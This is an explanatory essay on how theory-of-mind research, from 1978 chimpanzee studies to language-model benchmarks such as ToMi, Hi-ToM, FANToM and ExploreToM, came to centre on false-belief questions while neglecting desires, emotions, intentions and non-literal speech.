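# Why theory-of-mind research focuses on belief questions, and what it misses about desires, emotions and non-literal communication

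## What theory of mind is and how it is tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, wishes and feelings, to other people and oneself, and to use them to predict and explain what people do. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, mostly in young children. More recently, computer scientists have begun to test for it in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both groups have relied heavily on one kind of question, in which a character holds a mistaken belief and the child or model has to say what that character thinks or will do next.

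Ordinary conversation requires much more than that. Suppose Nadia shares a flat with Tom and Ben. She left a slice of cake in the fridge this morning, and Tom saw Ben eat it at lunchtime. Nadia comes home after a bad day at work and sits down near Tom, who is reading beside an open window. "It's cold in here, isn't it?" she says to him. Then she gets up and says, "At least there's cake." To respond sensibly, Tom has to understand that Nadia believes the cake is still in the fridge, that she wants it, that she is already low and will feel worse when she finds it gone, and that her remark about the cold is a request to shut the window. He could recognise her false belief and miss the rest, in which case he might tell her the cake is gone and go on reading with the window open.

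### The term and its meanings

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wanted to know whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, so an observer has to infer them, and because these inferences can be used to predict behaviour. They had a wide range of states in mind. They listed purpose or intention first, as the state people attribute most often, followed by believing, thinking, knowing, guessing, doubting and pretending.

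Premack and Woodruff's own experiment was mainly about purposes. A chimpanzee named Sarah watched videotapes of a person struggling to get bananas that were, for example, hanging overhead or lying outside a cage. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, none of which involved a false belief. Premack and Woodruff favored the explanation that Sarah thought the person wanted the bananas and knew how to reach them.

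Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, collected definitions from a panel of 45 researchers and found that "theory of mind" now has two meanings. It can mean the ability itself or the hypothesis that people exercise this ability by applying everyday psychological concepts and rules of thumb. The panel recommended "mentalizing" for the ability and "theory of mind" only for the hypothesis, and 80% of its members agreed with this narrower definition. Research on language models still uses "theory of mind" in the broad sense of the ability, as in the opening sentence above.

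Quesque and colleagues also separate the ability from empathy, which they define as experiencing another person's feelings while keeping them distinct from one's own. Tom can work out that Nadia will be disappointed without feeling disappointed himself.

### The moved object and the unexpected contents

Two tests, both for young children, supply the pattern for most later work. The better known is the Sally-Anne test. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used it to study autistic children, following a puppet play that the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had devised. The experimenter acts out a short story with props:

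1. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away.
2. While she is gone, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble.

The right answer is the basket, since Sally did not see the move. Children typically give this answer from about age four, according to Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), whereas most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble really is. Children are usually also asked where the marble is now and where it was at the beginning. If a child cannot answer these questions, they have not followed the story, so their wrong answer about Sally is weak evidence about how well they understand other minds.

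"Where will Sally look?" is a false-belief question, one whose right answer depends on what a character wrongly believes rather than on how things are. A child who simply reports the marble's location will give a different answer from a child who is thinking about Sally, so the experimenter can tell them apart. However, Sally will look in the basket only if she wants her marble, and the story establishes in advance that she does.

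The second test uses a tube of Smarties, a brand of sugar-coated chocolates. The experimenter shows the child the closed tube and asks what is in it, and the child says Smarties. The experimenter then opens the tube, shows the child that it holds pencils, closes it again, and asks what somebody who has not looked inside will think it contains. The child passes by answering "Smarties" and fails by answering "pencils". The false belief comes from misleading packaging, not from an object being moved unseen as in the first test, and the child has to understand that the packaging will mislead the next person too.

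Children can fail the test for several reasons. Perner, Leekam and Wimmer (1987), in *Three-year-olds' difficulty with false belief*, tried to separate four. Three-year-olds might lack the concept of a false belief, forget the essential facts of the story, fail to understand the normal expectations from which a false belief arises (that a Smarties tube holds Smarties), or misunderstand what the experimenter means by the question. The paper argued for the first explanation. The other three still matter for test design, because each is a reason for failing that is unrelated to understanding minds.

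In another version of the task, the experimenter asks children what they thought was in the tube before it was opened. Younger children typically fail to acknowledge that they were wrong (Bloom and German, 2000). This version tests children's understanding of their own minds, which the definition also covers, although nearly all the later work on language models concerns other people.

### True beliefs and beliefs about beliefs

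If Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, her belief is correct, and the right answer to the same question is now the box. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of tests and of attempts to improve the models, calls this a true-belief question. It serves as a control because someone who always names the marble's first hiding place will pass the false-belief version without considering what Sally saw but fail the true-belief version, while someone who always names its actual location will do the reverse. Passing both requires some attention to what Sally saw or to another cue in the story that separates the two cases.

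Questions also differ in order, the number of nested mental states that the answer requires. "Where is the marble?" is zero-order. "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is first-order. "Where does Anne think Sally will look for her marble?" is second-order, since it concerns one person's view of another person's mind.

The classic second-order story involves an ice-cream van. John and Mary are in the park, where the ice-cream man tells them that he will stay all afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then tells John that he is leaving for the church, and on his way there he meets Mary and tells her too. John does not know that they met. The test question is where John thinks Mary will go to buy ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because John mistakenly thinks Mary still believes the van is there.

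Nesting can go further, and some tests for language models go to the fourth order. Premack and Woodruff remarked that about four steps are enough to make people uncomfortable. But a question about what Ann thinks Bob thinks Carol thinks about a marble is still a question about belief, and a correct answer does not show whether a model can recognise a wish, a mood or a joke.

### Seven kinds of mental state

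To describe what a theory-of-mind test covers, researchers usually use Abilities in Theory of Mind Space (ATOMS), a list of seven categories. Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, brought it from developmental psychology to the study of language models. The table below gives each category with a question about Nadia.

| Category | What it covers | Sample question | Expected answer |
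|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | What a person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly | Where does Nadia think the cake is? | In the fridge |
| Desires | What a person wants or prefers, whether or not they act on it | What would Nadia like to eat? | The cake |
| Intentions | What a person has set out to do, and the aim behind an action | Why does Nadia get up? | To fetch the cake |
| Emotions | What a person feels, including feelings they hide | How will Nadia feel when she opens the fridge? | Disappointed |
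| Knowledge | What a person knows, or has had no chance to find out | Does Nadia know that Ben ate the cake? | No |
| Percepts | What a person sees, hears or otherwise senses from where they are | Can Nadia see Ben's plate from her chair? | No, it is in the kitchen |
| Non-literal communication | Speech whose meaning differs from its words, or that makes sense only through the speaker's state of mind: irony, hints, jokes, white lies, faux pas (remarks that embarrass or hurt by accident) | What does Nadia want Tom to do when she says that it is cold? | Shut the window |

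Ma and colleagues distinguish desires from intentions by commitment: a desire motivates a person without committing them to anything, while an intention is a choice the person means to carry out. Nadia wanted the cake all afternoon at her desk, but she only decided to get it when she stood up. Knowledge and percepts are closely linked, since what people know often depends on what they have seen. Many knowledge tests for children are about not knowing, such as whether someone who has not looked into a box can know what is in it.

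The ATOMS list came out of a review of tests for children under six. The reviewers collected the existing tests and grouped them by what each one measured. The list therefore describes what psychologists had tested, not how the mind is built, and it does not imply that people have seven separate faculties or that the seven are equally important. Trust and promising, which Premack and Woodruff singled out as important states, have no category of their own. Ma and colleagues chose the list partly because tests for small children have simple set-ups, without complicated physical or social interaction, which makes them easier to adapt for a language model.

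The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Non-literal communication is a kind of speech rather than a mental state, and listeners understand it through the speaker's beliefs, wishes and feelings. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of test questions in Chinese and English, illustrates theory of mind with a comment on a room's temperature that is really a request to close a window. Such a hint is non-literal, but *CogToM* classifies under intentions its hinting task, in which the solver infers from an indirect remark what the speaker wants.

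Other test items belong to two categories at once. *CoMMET* (2026), a set of questions with pictures, includes one about which apple a grandfather will pick. The solver has to work out first which apples he can see, which is a percept question, and then that he believes the medium-sized apple is the big one, which is a belief question. The seven categories are therefore most useful as a checklist for noticing what a test leaves out.

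### Benchmarks and enhancement methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models in the same way so they can compare scores. An answer key lists the answers that count as correct. In a typical item from *CogToM*, Xiaoming, who loves extreme sports, pulls Xiaohong onto a roller coaster. He screams throughout the ride, and she keeps her eyes tightly shut. The model has to choose how each of them feels from excitement, surprise, fear and regret, and the key gives excitement for him and fear for her. *CogToM* has 8,513 questions. Tong and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in different orders, and used the average share of correct answers as its score.

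Stories determine the answers to some categories of question more firmly than others. Nadia's story establishes where she thinks the cake is, but it leaves open whether she will be disappointed or furious with Ben, so whoever writes the answer key has to decide.

An enhancement method is any technique for improving a model's performance on such questions. Some methods change only the prompt, the text a user gives the model, for instance by telling the model to list what a character has witnessed before it answers. Others train the model further on examples or attach a separate program that does part of the reasoning. Researchers usually judge a method by whether it raises scores on existing benchmarks, so a benchmark's coverage (which kinds of mental state it tests, and in what proportions) also influences which methods look successful.

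That coverage is uneven. Chen and colleagues describe beliefs as the most extensively studied of the seven states, and report that most enhancement methods deal with questions about belief. The imbalance remained in October 2026. *Jev-ToM* (2026), which compares models across several categories, takes its belief questions from eight benchmarks and its questions on social and non-literal meaning from two. A good score for "theory of mind" has thus often reflected answers to questions like where Nadia thinks the cake is, with little or no evidence about questions on her mood or the window. The question is how one category of seven came to stand for all of them, and what is lost as a result. How much is lost depends largely on whether a person or a model that answers belief questions well can also handle the other six categories.

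## Why psychologists chose false belief as the test

The false-belief question arose from objections to the conclusion that the chimpanzee Sarah understood what people wanted and knew. Premack and Woodruff suspected that motives were simpler to attribute than knowledge or belief, and planned further tests of whether she could tell knowing from guessing and pretending from the real thing. Several philosophers replied in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which had published Premack and Woodruff's experiment, and asked for a test of belief instead, preferably false belief. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues trace the field's focus on belief to those replies.

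### The 1978 debate

Sarah might have picked the right photographs just by understanding boxes and bananas, without thinking about anybody's mind. Standing on a box brings a person closer to bananas on the ceiling whatever that person believes. Bloom and German (2000) explain the problem with a simpler case in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. If there is chocolate in a basket and somebody is looking for food, an observer can predict that the person will look in the basket because the chocolate is there. This correct prediction is no evidence that the observer understands beliefs.

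A false belief avoids this difficulty. The table compares two children who hear the story of Sally's marble. One considers only where the marble is, and the other considers where Sally thinks it is.

| What happens in the story | Child who considers only the marble | Child who considers Sally's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Sally watches Anne move the marble to the box, so her belief is true | Box | Box |
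| Sally is away when Anne moves the marble, so her belief is false | Box | Basket |

Of the 1978 proposals, Gilbert Harman's came closest to the test that psychologists later adopted. In his scenario, one chimpanzee looks on while a second sees a banana go into one of two pots. Somebody then distracts the second chimpanzee and moves the banana to the other pot. Harman argued that the onlooker has some conception of belief if it expects the second chimpanzee to reach into the original pot.

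Daniel Dennett's example of a false belief came from a Punch and Judy show. Young children squeal with delight as Punch prepares to throw a box over a cliff, because they know he wrongly thinks Judy is still inside. According to Neurodiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, a podcast episode for which Dennett gave an interview, he wanted experimenters to look for spontaneous reactions such as laughter. He thought verbal questions would make the results impossible to interpret. Psychologists adopted false belief as the test, but they used verbal questions.

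Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested letting the chimpanzee Sarah see somebody turn a key while the person in the scene was not looking, or sneak a box away behind a screen. He also rejected Premack and Woodruff's idea that an observer could work out motives first and knowledge later. We can infer what people think from what they do only if we assume something about what they want, and vice versa, so an experimenter who studies one has to control the other. Bennett proposed giving Sarah plenty of evidence that the other party shared her values, so that she would credit it with roughly her own motives.

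Later false-belief stories control the motive more simply, by stating it. In the best-known early story, a boy called Maxi puts away some chocolate, and his mother moves it while he is out. Origins of Mind, a set of philosophy lectures, retells the story with "He wants his chocolate" as the last line before the test question. Because the story states the desire, a correct answer is very weak evidence that the child being tested could have worked out what Maxi wanted.

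### Whether the argument singles out belief

The reasoning in the table requires a case in which someone who relies only on the facts of the situation, or only on their own state of mind, will give the wrong answer. Desires, as well as beliefs, can provide such a case. Suppose Tom prefers crisps and Nadia prefers cake. To pass her the food she prefers, Tom has to take account of her taste instead of assuming she shares his. Even 18-month-olds can do something similar, handing an adult the food she seems to like instead of their own favourite.

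Such a test rules out the possibility that the child is simply reporting their own preference, but it does not show that the child understands how a mind can get the world wrong. The child might treat the adult's liking as a link between the adult and the food, much like the link between the adult and a coat she owns. Nothing in the situation is false, since one person can like crisps while the other likes cake. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) make this distinction in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*. A simple understanding of desire requires only the idea of an inner urge towards something in the world, whereas an understanding of belief requires the idea of a representation, which depicts the world and may depict it wrongly.

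Tests of knowledge fall in between. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill that Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds saw someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf while a parent was either watching or absent. When they later asked the parent for help getting it, they named the toy and gestured towards the shelf more often if the parent had been absent. They seem to have taken into account what the parent did not know, although the experiment did not require the parent to believe anything false.

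The 1978 argument thus supports using false belief to test one thing, whether someone understands that minds can misrepresent the world. It gives no reason to treat that understanding as the whole of theory of mind. Most developmental psychologists think children reason about desires before they reason about beliefs, and there are reasons to expect this. Steglich-Petersen and Michael argue that the concept of desire alone lets a child do much of what is usually thought to require both concepts, whereas the concept of belief is much less useful without desire. Van Cleave and Gauker, in *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks*, propose an explanation based on language, in which talk of desires grows out of giving commands and talk of beliefs grows out of making assertions.

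### Why the task caught on

Psychologists may have taken up the philosophers' suggestion partly because the test produced interesting results. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tried it on children aged three to nine, using the story of Maxi's chocolate and a second story. None of the children aged three to four pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. The younger children's mistakes were also systematic. Guessing between two hiding places would be right about half the time, but three-year-olds usually do worse because they keep naming the place where the chocolate really is.

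Wellman and colleagues later pooled 178 studies containing 591 test conditions. Children went from below chance to above it during the preschool years, in various countries and on many versions of the task. A model that combined age, country and four features of the task accounted for 55% of the variation in results. The pattern also extends to children's understanding of their own earlier beliefs. Sobel notes in *Growing out of your own mind* that the pooled studies gave little evidence that children answered differently when asked what another person would think was in a misleading container than when asked what they themselves had thought.

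Psychologists also used the task to study autism. In the 1985 experiment with Sally and Anne, 16 of the 20 autistic children failed the belief question, while 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome passed it, although the autistic group had the higher average mental age. This suggested a specific difficulty with beliefs rather than a general difficulty with reasoning. Psychologists soon used false-belief scores as a measure of children's understanding of minds in general. Wellman and colleagues cite studies of whether family conversation, pretend play or family structure affects that understanding, all of which used false-belief performance as a main outcome.

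The false-belief task was also convenient. A child points to one of two places, and the story determines which is right, whereas questions about feelings often have no single right answer. But psychologists score many desire and emotion tests as right or wrong too, so convenience explains only part of the preference. It also has a drawback, because some studies use only one or two questions, so each child's score depends heavily on luck.

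Philosophy gave psychologists another reason to focus on belief. On a traditional view, knowledge is a belief that meets extra conditions, such as being true and supported by good reasons. If people think about minds in the same way, they need the concept of belief before they can recognise knowledge, so a psychologist studying the foundations should begin with belief. Bennett took a similar view in his commentary, where he called belief about belief the "rock-bottom" matter and advised leaving the difference between knowing and guessing until later.

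Finally, desire tasks were too easy for the age group that interested psychologists most. Henry Wellman and David Liu showed this in 2004 with a scale that orders several tasks by difficulty for children aged three to five. The child has to recognise, in this order:

1. that another person wants something different from what the child wants;
2. that another person believes something different, when the child does not know which of them is right;
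3. that someone who has not looked in a box does not know what is in it;
4. that someone will have a false belief about what a familiar package contains;
5. that someone can feel one emotion and show another.

Nearly all the children passed the desire task, about six in ten passed the false-belief task and about a third passed the task on hidden emotion. The desire task therefore had a ceiling effect, meaning that scores were so near the maximum that they barely distinguished one child from another. If 95% of children pass a task, fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs will include one child who passed and one who failed (2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095), compared with nearly half if 60% pass (2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48).

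False belief separated preschoolers better than the easiest desire task did, so psychologists who wanted to compare children of that age had good reason to prefer it. The same reason would not favour false belief among toddlers or ten-year-olds. Hidden emotion also separated the preschoolers well, so difficulty alone cannot explain why belief became the usual measure.

### How concentrated the research became

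The review that produced the ATOMS list covered 220 measures for children under six, drawn from 830 studies published between 1983 and 2019. The percentages for studies add up to more than 100 because many studies used several measures.

| Category | Share of the 220 measures | Share of the 830 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 22.3% | 75.5% |
| Emotions | 16.8% | 23.9% |
| Desires | 11.8% | 21.4% |
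| Knowledge | 11.4% | 19.6% |
| Percepts | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Intentions | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| Non-literal communication | 7.3% | 3.6% |

A further 25 measures covered several categories at once.

Psychologists had devised many other tests but used belief tests far more often. About half the studies used a container with unexpected contents, like the Smarties tube, and nearly as many used an object that is moved while somebody is away. Fewer than one study in twenty tested intentions, which Premack and Woodruff had listed first among the states people attribute to one another. Some researchers used only one task from the Wellman and Liu scale, a broad test.

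The review's method probably exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. The reviewers' search terms included "false belief" but not "emotion" or "irony". They also placed each measure in one category even if it involved several. For instance, in one story an elephant expects her favourite drink and does not know that someone has replaced it. The child has to say how the elephant feels, but the reviewers counted the story as a belief test. The age limit matters too, because children keep learning to understand sarcasm and white lies well after the age of six. These choices probably do not explain the whole gap between 75.5% and the next highest figure, 23.9%.

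Phillips and colleagues found a similar imbalance by a cruder method. In January 2018 they searched Google Scholar for works that contained "theory of mind" and a phrase such as "belief task" or "belief test", and found 7,930. The equivalent search for tests of knowledge or ignorance found 897, a ratio of nearly nine to one. Only the belief search also included the word "condition", as in "belief condition", so the two counts are not strictly comparable. In the review of children's tests, the ratio of belief to knowledge was a little under four to one.

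### Two reasons to doubt the task

One of Bloom and German's two objections to this reliance is that passing the task takes more than theory of mind. A child must also keep track of the story and understand the question. Beliefs are usually true, so even a child who knows that they can be false has to override the sensible assumption that a given belief is true. When experimenters simplify the task, three-year-olds often pass, but this lowers the age of success by only about six months to a year.

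Three-year-olds also fail similar tasks that do not involve beliefs. In one, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows. In another, the experimenter puts a marble in a box and hides both behind a screen, then moves a second marble from a replica box to a replica basket in front of the screen. The child has to say where the hidden marble is. These failures suggest that three-year-olds have trouble setting aside what is in front of them, whether or not the task involves beliefs. Older autistic children pass both tasks but still fail the Sally task. Bloom and German accept that these children's difficulty does seem specific to false beliefs.

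The meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues answers part of this objection. Some changes to the task raised scores, but younger children still did worse than older ones. They concluded that children's understanding of belief changes with age, and that confusing tests don't explain the improvement. However, an improvement that persists when the wording or props change could still reflect a growing ability to resist an obvious answer.

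In *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, Devine and Hughes examined 102 studies with 9,994 participants aged three to six. They found a moderate association between false-belief scores and executive function, the set of abilities people use to control their attention and hold back a first response. This association could arise because the false-belief task makes heavy general demands, because the two abilities share concepts, or because one helps the other to develop.

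Bloom and German also object that theory of mind involves more than passing the task. Before their second birthday, children join in pretend play, recognise other people's goals and copy what an adult was trying to do even when the adult failed. Typical three-year-olds and older autistic children may get the same failing score, but the three-year-olds are much better at communicating, pretending and engaging with other people. Bloom and German think it is a mistake to describe both groups as lacking theory of mind. They suggest that psychologists may be so attached to the task because it is the one measure of theory of mind on which young children do badly.

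The strength of this second objection depends on what counts as theory of mind. Many researchers regard imitation and following someone's gaze as precursors, which is why the ATOMS list leaves them out. Other researchers have gone further than Bloom and German and argued that infants already understand false beliefs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes that claim as contentious, with many contradictory findings, and reports that most researchers still think children acquire theory of mind in the preschool years.

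Bloom and German rejected the task as a general test of whether somebody has a theory of mind but, despite the title of their paper, did not want to abolish it. They thought that passing reveals a great deal, though failing reveals little, so a two-year-old or a chimpanzee who passed would be "big news". They also recommended using the task to compare how hard people find reasoning about beliefs, photographs and drawings, and to study older children and adults with cognitive or linguistic impairments.

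### Whether knowledge comes before belief

Phillips and colleagues challenge the philosophical assumption behind the focus on belief. They argue that people directly recognise what others know, without first working out what those others believe, and that this ability is more basic than recognising beliefs.

They identify knowledge by four features. First, it has to be true. If Ben has eaten the cake, Nadia cannot know that it is in the fridge. Second, a belief that is true by luck is not enough. Suppose a man's house key has fallen out of his pocket without his noticing, and he has forgotten that he is also carrying a spare. He is right to believe that he has a key on him, but he does not know it. Third, we can recognise that other people know things we do not. Fourth, knowledge is not tied to one sense, since people can gain it by looking, listening or reasoning.

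Phillips and colleagues argue that non-human primates attribute knowledge but not belief, and that children attribute knowledge earlier than belief. Adults judge what somebody knows more quickly than what somebody believes, and some patients who have trouble with beliefs may still be able to recognise knowledge. Phillips and colleagues suggest that the main purpose of recognising knowledge is to learn from other people. A child who wants to find the biscuits, for example, needs to identify someone who knows where they are, and has little need to track other people's mistaken beliefs. If this is right, the false-belief task tests a later and more specialised ability, and the 1978 demand for cases in which belief and reality differ drew attention away from the ordinary cases in which people learn about the world from what others know.

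This argument has met resistance. The evidence from apes is less clear than it once seemed. Christopher Krupenye and colleagues in 2016, and David Buttelmann and colleagues in 2017, found that great apes can anticipate what a person with a false belief will do, though other explanations also fit those results. Hannes Rakoczy and Marina Proft replied in 2022 that whether an understanding of knowledge comes before an understanding of belief depends on what "knowledge" means. They accept that a thin form of it, keeping track of what someone has seen or otherwise come across, comes early. But they argue that the full concept, which includes the contrast between knowing and merely believing, develops together with the concept of belief. Perner contributed to a commentary, *Teleology first*, whose subtitle puts goals before both knowledge and belief, which is closer to the order Premack and Woodruff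 had proposed.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Another difficulty comes from a 2010 study by William Fabricius and colleagues, which reported that many four- and five-year-olds who answered false-belief questions correctly got true-belief questions wrong. This is surprising, because a child can answer a true-belief question just by saying where the marble is.

Fabricius and colleagues proposed that these children rely on two rules and do not consider beliefs at all. The rules are that people who cannot see something do not know about it, and that people who do not know will get it wrong. These rules produce the right answer to the usual story by accident. Sally did not see the marble move, so she does not know where it is and will go to the wrong place, which is the basket. The same rules fail when a Smarties tube really contains Smarties. A newcomer has not looked inside, so the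 child reasons that the newcomer does not know what is there and will say something other than Smarties.

Rakoczy and Nese Oktay-Gür argued that children get true-belief questions wrong because the questions seem odd to them. When everyone can see that a person's belief is correct, a five-year-old who is asked about it may suspect a trick and look for a less obvious answer. Children did much better when the experimenters changed the task so that the question no longer seemed strange. If this explanation is right, four- and five-year-olds do understand beliefs, and the true-belief question is a less straightforward control than it appears.

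Adding a third container, such as a bag that has been empty throughout, can help distinguish the explanations. A child who reasons only that Sally will look in the wrong place has no reason to choose the basket over the bag, whereas a child who understands what she believes will still choose the basket.

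## How belief questions came to dominate language-model benchmarks

Computer scientists took up the false-belief task partly because it suited the tests they already used. In the late 2010s, researchers who built question-answering programs often compared them on bAbI, a set of 20 toy reasoning tasks from Facebook. In a typical task, people walk from room to room and the program has to say where one of them is now. Within a few years the best programs failed only one or two of the tasks, so researchers looked for harder tasks that they could write in the same way.

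The Sally-Anne story, in which characters come and go and a marble is moved, needs only small changes to fit the bAbI format. In 2017 Erin Grant and colleagues wrote bAbI-style stories with first-order belief questions. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues added second-order questions and control questions, in a dataset that later researchers call ToM-bAbi. In summarizing the psychology, they note that most two-year-olds understand what other people want and see, but every question in the dataset is about where an object is, where it was, or where somebody thinks it is.

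### How a program writes the stories and the answers

For ToM-bAbi, Nematzadeh and colleagues wrote a grammar that lists people, objects and permitted actions, and a program combined these into stories. In 2019, Le, Boureau and Nickel introduced a better-known successor, ToMi, in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*. The ToMi program records what each character believes as it writes a story. The table shows such a record for a story in the same style.

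| Event | Who is in the kitchen | Where the cake is | Where Nadia thinks it is | Where Ben thinks Nadia thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben and Nadia enter; the cake is in the fridge | Ben, Nadia | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Nadia leaves | Ben | Fridge | Fridge | Fridge |
| Ben moves the cake to the cupboard | Ben | Cupboard | Fridge | Fridge |
| Ben leaves | Nobody | Cupboard | Fridge | Fridge |
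| Nadia comes back | Nadia | Cupboard | Cupboard | Fridge |

A few rules are enough to fill in the table. When something happens, only the people in the room update their beliefs. A person who enters a room sees where everything is, because Nematzadeh and colleagues treat all containers as transparent. Ben's view of what Nadia believes changes only if he is there when she learns something. He has left by the time she returns, so he still thinks she expects to find the cake in the fridge.

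The program can then read the answers off the record. They depend on where the story stops:

| Question | Story stops after Ben moves the cake | Story continues until Nadia comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Reality: where is the cake really? | Cupboard | Cupboard |
| Memory: where was the cake at first? | Fridge | Fridge |
| First-order: where will Nadia look for the cake? | Fridge | Cupboard |
| Second-order: where does Ben think Nadia will look for it? | Fridge | Fridge |

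The rules determine these answers, so nobody has to interpret the story or settle a disagreement about it. The program can also generate as many stories as researchers want. ToM-bAbi came with training sets of 10,000 examples.

A researcher might also want to ask how Nadia feels when she finds that the cake has moved, but the record has no column for feelings. The researcher could add a rule that people are sad when an object they want is missing. The program would then give "sad" as the answer in every such story, and a model could score full marks by checking whether the object was missing. The rule would also be only the researcher's guess, since Nadia might instead be annoyed with Ben, or relieved because she is trying to give up sugar.

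Jokes raise a similar problem. If Nadia finds the cake in the cupboard and says, "How tidy you are, Ben," she may be thanking him or complaining that the cake has gone stale. The entrances, exits and moves are the same in both cases, so no one can calculate her meaning from them.

Programs can generate questions that mention emotions, but the answers may still depend on who was present. Ma and colleagues generated such questions in a pilot study of ten tasks, with 100 examples each, in which simulated characters move around a grid. In the emotion task, a character either witnesses or misses a morally charged event, and the model has to predict the character's reaction. An emotional reaction is the correct answer only if the character saw the event, so a model could answer correctly by working out what the character saw, with only a crude idea of what people feel.

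ToMi's treatment of preferences is even more limited. The program inserts up to two sentences in which a character likes, dislikes, loves or hates an object or container, but these are distractors that don't affect any answer.

### Deeper nesting, dialogue and adversarial search

All the neural networks that Nematzadeh and colleagues tested failed, and one failure showed how misleading such data can be. A memory network, which stores a story's sentences and looks up the relevant ones, did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones, although people find second-order questions harder. The answer to the second-order question is the first hiding place in both kinds of false-belief story, while the answer to the first-order question varies, as in the table above. When the researchers changed the answer key so that the first-order answers were also the same in both kinds of story,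 the network's median accuracy rose to nearly 100%, which showed that it could learn which place went with which question even when the answer was wrong.

Later benchmarks mostly tried to block such shortcuts. In ToMi, Le and colleagues shuffled the order of events, had a third character enter and leave, and included equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order stories. They also proposed counting a story as solved only if a model answered all its questions correctly.

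*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark with more deeply nested beliefs, using five characters per story and questions up to the fourth order. Its stories average about 26 lines, compared with nine in ToMi. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered about 59% of the questions correctly in June 2023. When an answer counted only if the model had also correctly answered all the lower-order questions about the same story, results fell from nearly perfect at order zero to nearly zero at the fourth order.

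Hi-ToM also has characters who lie about where things are. This makes beliefs harder to compute, because they depend on whom each listener trusts. The benchmark uses a fixed rule: listeners believe a speaker who left the room after they did, because that speaker may have seen more recent events. Answer keys for belief questions thus also depend on some human decisions, although here the model is given the rules alongside each story. The questions still cover only where an object is or where somebody thinks it is, not why a character lied or how the person deceived would feel about it.

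*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) was still using Hi-ToM as a test in October 2026, with 15 possible answers per question, so guessing gives a score of about 7%. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) tested theory of mind up to the sixth order and found that GPT-4 performed about as well as adults.

Some researchers varied the stories instead. *ToMChallenges* (2023) contains 30 versions each of the Sally-Anne and Smarties stories, with six questions per story. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues created BigToM by having a language model fill in story templates, as they describe in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). BigToM tests whether a model can infer a character's beliefs and future actions from what the character saw, and their beliefs from what they did. The stories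 also involve characters' desires, but the model has to supply a belief or an action.

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) built their benchmark, FANToM, from conversations instead of narratives because they thought a narrator's summary can give away too much, for instance by stating that Carlos did not see the apple move. It has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations that a language model wrote and people checked. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee while Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model has to say what breed Kailey would think the dog is, and the right answer is that she doesn't know. Other questions ask the model to list everyone who knows the information, or to answer yes or no for each person. Kim and colleagues explain that all the questions, whatever their format, require working out who is aware of the information.

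They chose this design for a theoretical reason. In their view, a valid test has to separate the other person's mental state from the test-taker's own, as the philosophers of 1978 also wanted. They assume that a machine has no emotions or intentions of its own that could be confused with a character's. It does have information, however, because it reads the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed. This argument explains their choice, but it does not rule out comparable tests of desire, such as stories about people with unusual tastes.

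The most elaborate story generator of this family is ExploreToM, which Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, designed to find stories that a particular model gets wrong. The program builds each story a few actions at a time and decides which unfinished story to extend by calculating a score:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here s is the story so far, and g(s) is the share of questions about it that the model answers correctly. The second term, h(s), is a penalty that grows as fewer random continuations of the story meet the researchers' requirements, such as a set number of people. The program continues stories with low scores, so it favours those that are both difficult for the model and usable. The stories can also include people who watch in secret or get distracted by their phones.

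In December 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9% on the hardest sets of stories, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. These are extreme results from a search for stories that the models would get wrong. On a broader sample of the stories found for each model, which included second-order questions, they scored 61% and 57%. Many of the errors had little to do with understanding minds. GPT-4o scored 37% on questions that every character would answer the same way, which only require following events, and 58% on questions where the characters' views differed.

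Sclar and colleagues' program treats many actions as interchangeable. Poisoning an apple, for example, is equivalent to moving it from a drawer to a fridge, since the same people witness the change and nobody else has reason to suspect it. This is correct for tracking beliefs. But the difference matters a great deal for understanding what the poisoner intends or how the others will feel when they find out, and ExploreToM has no questions about either.

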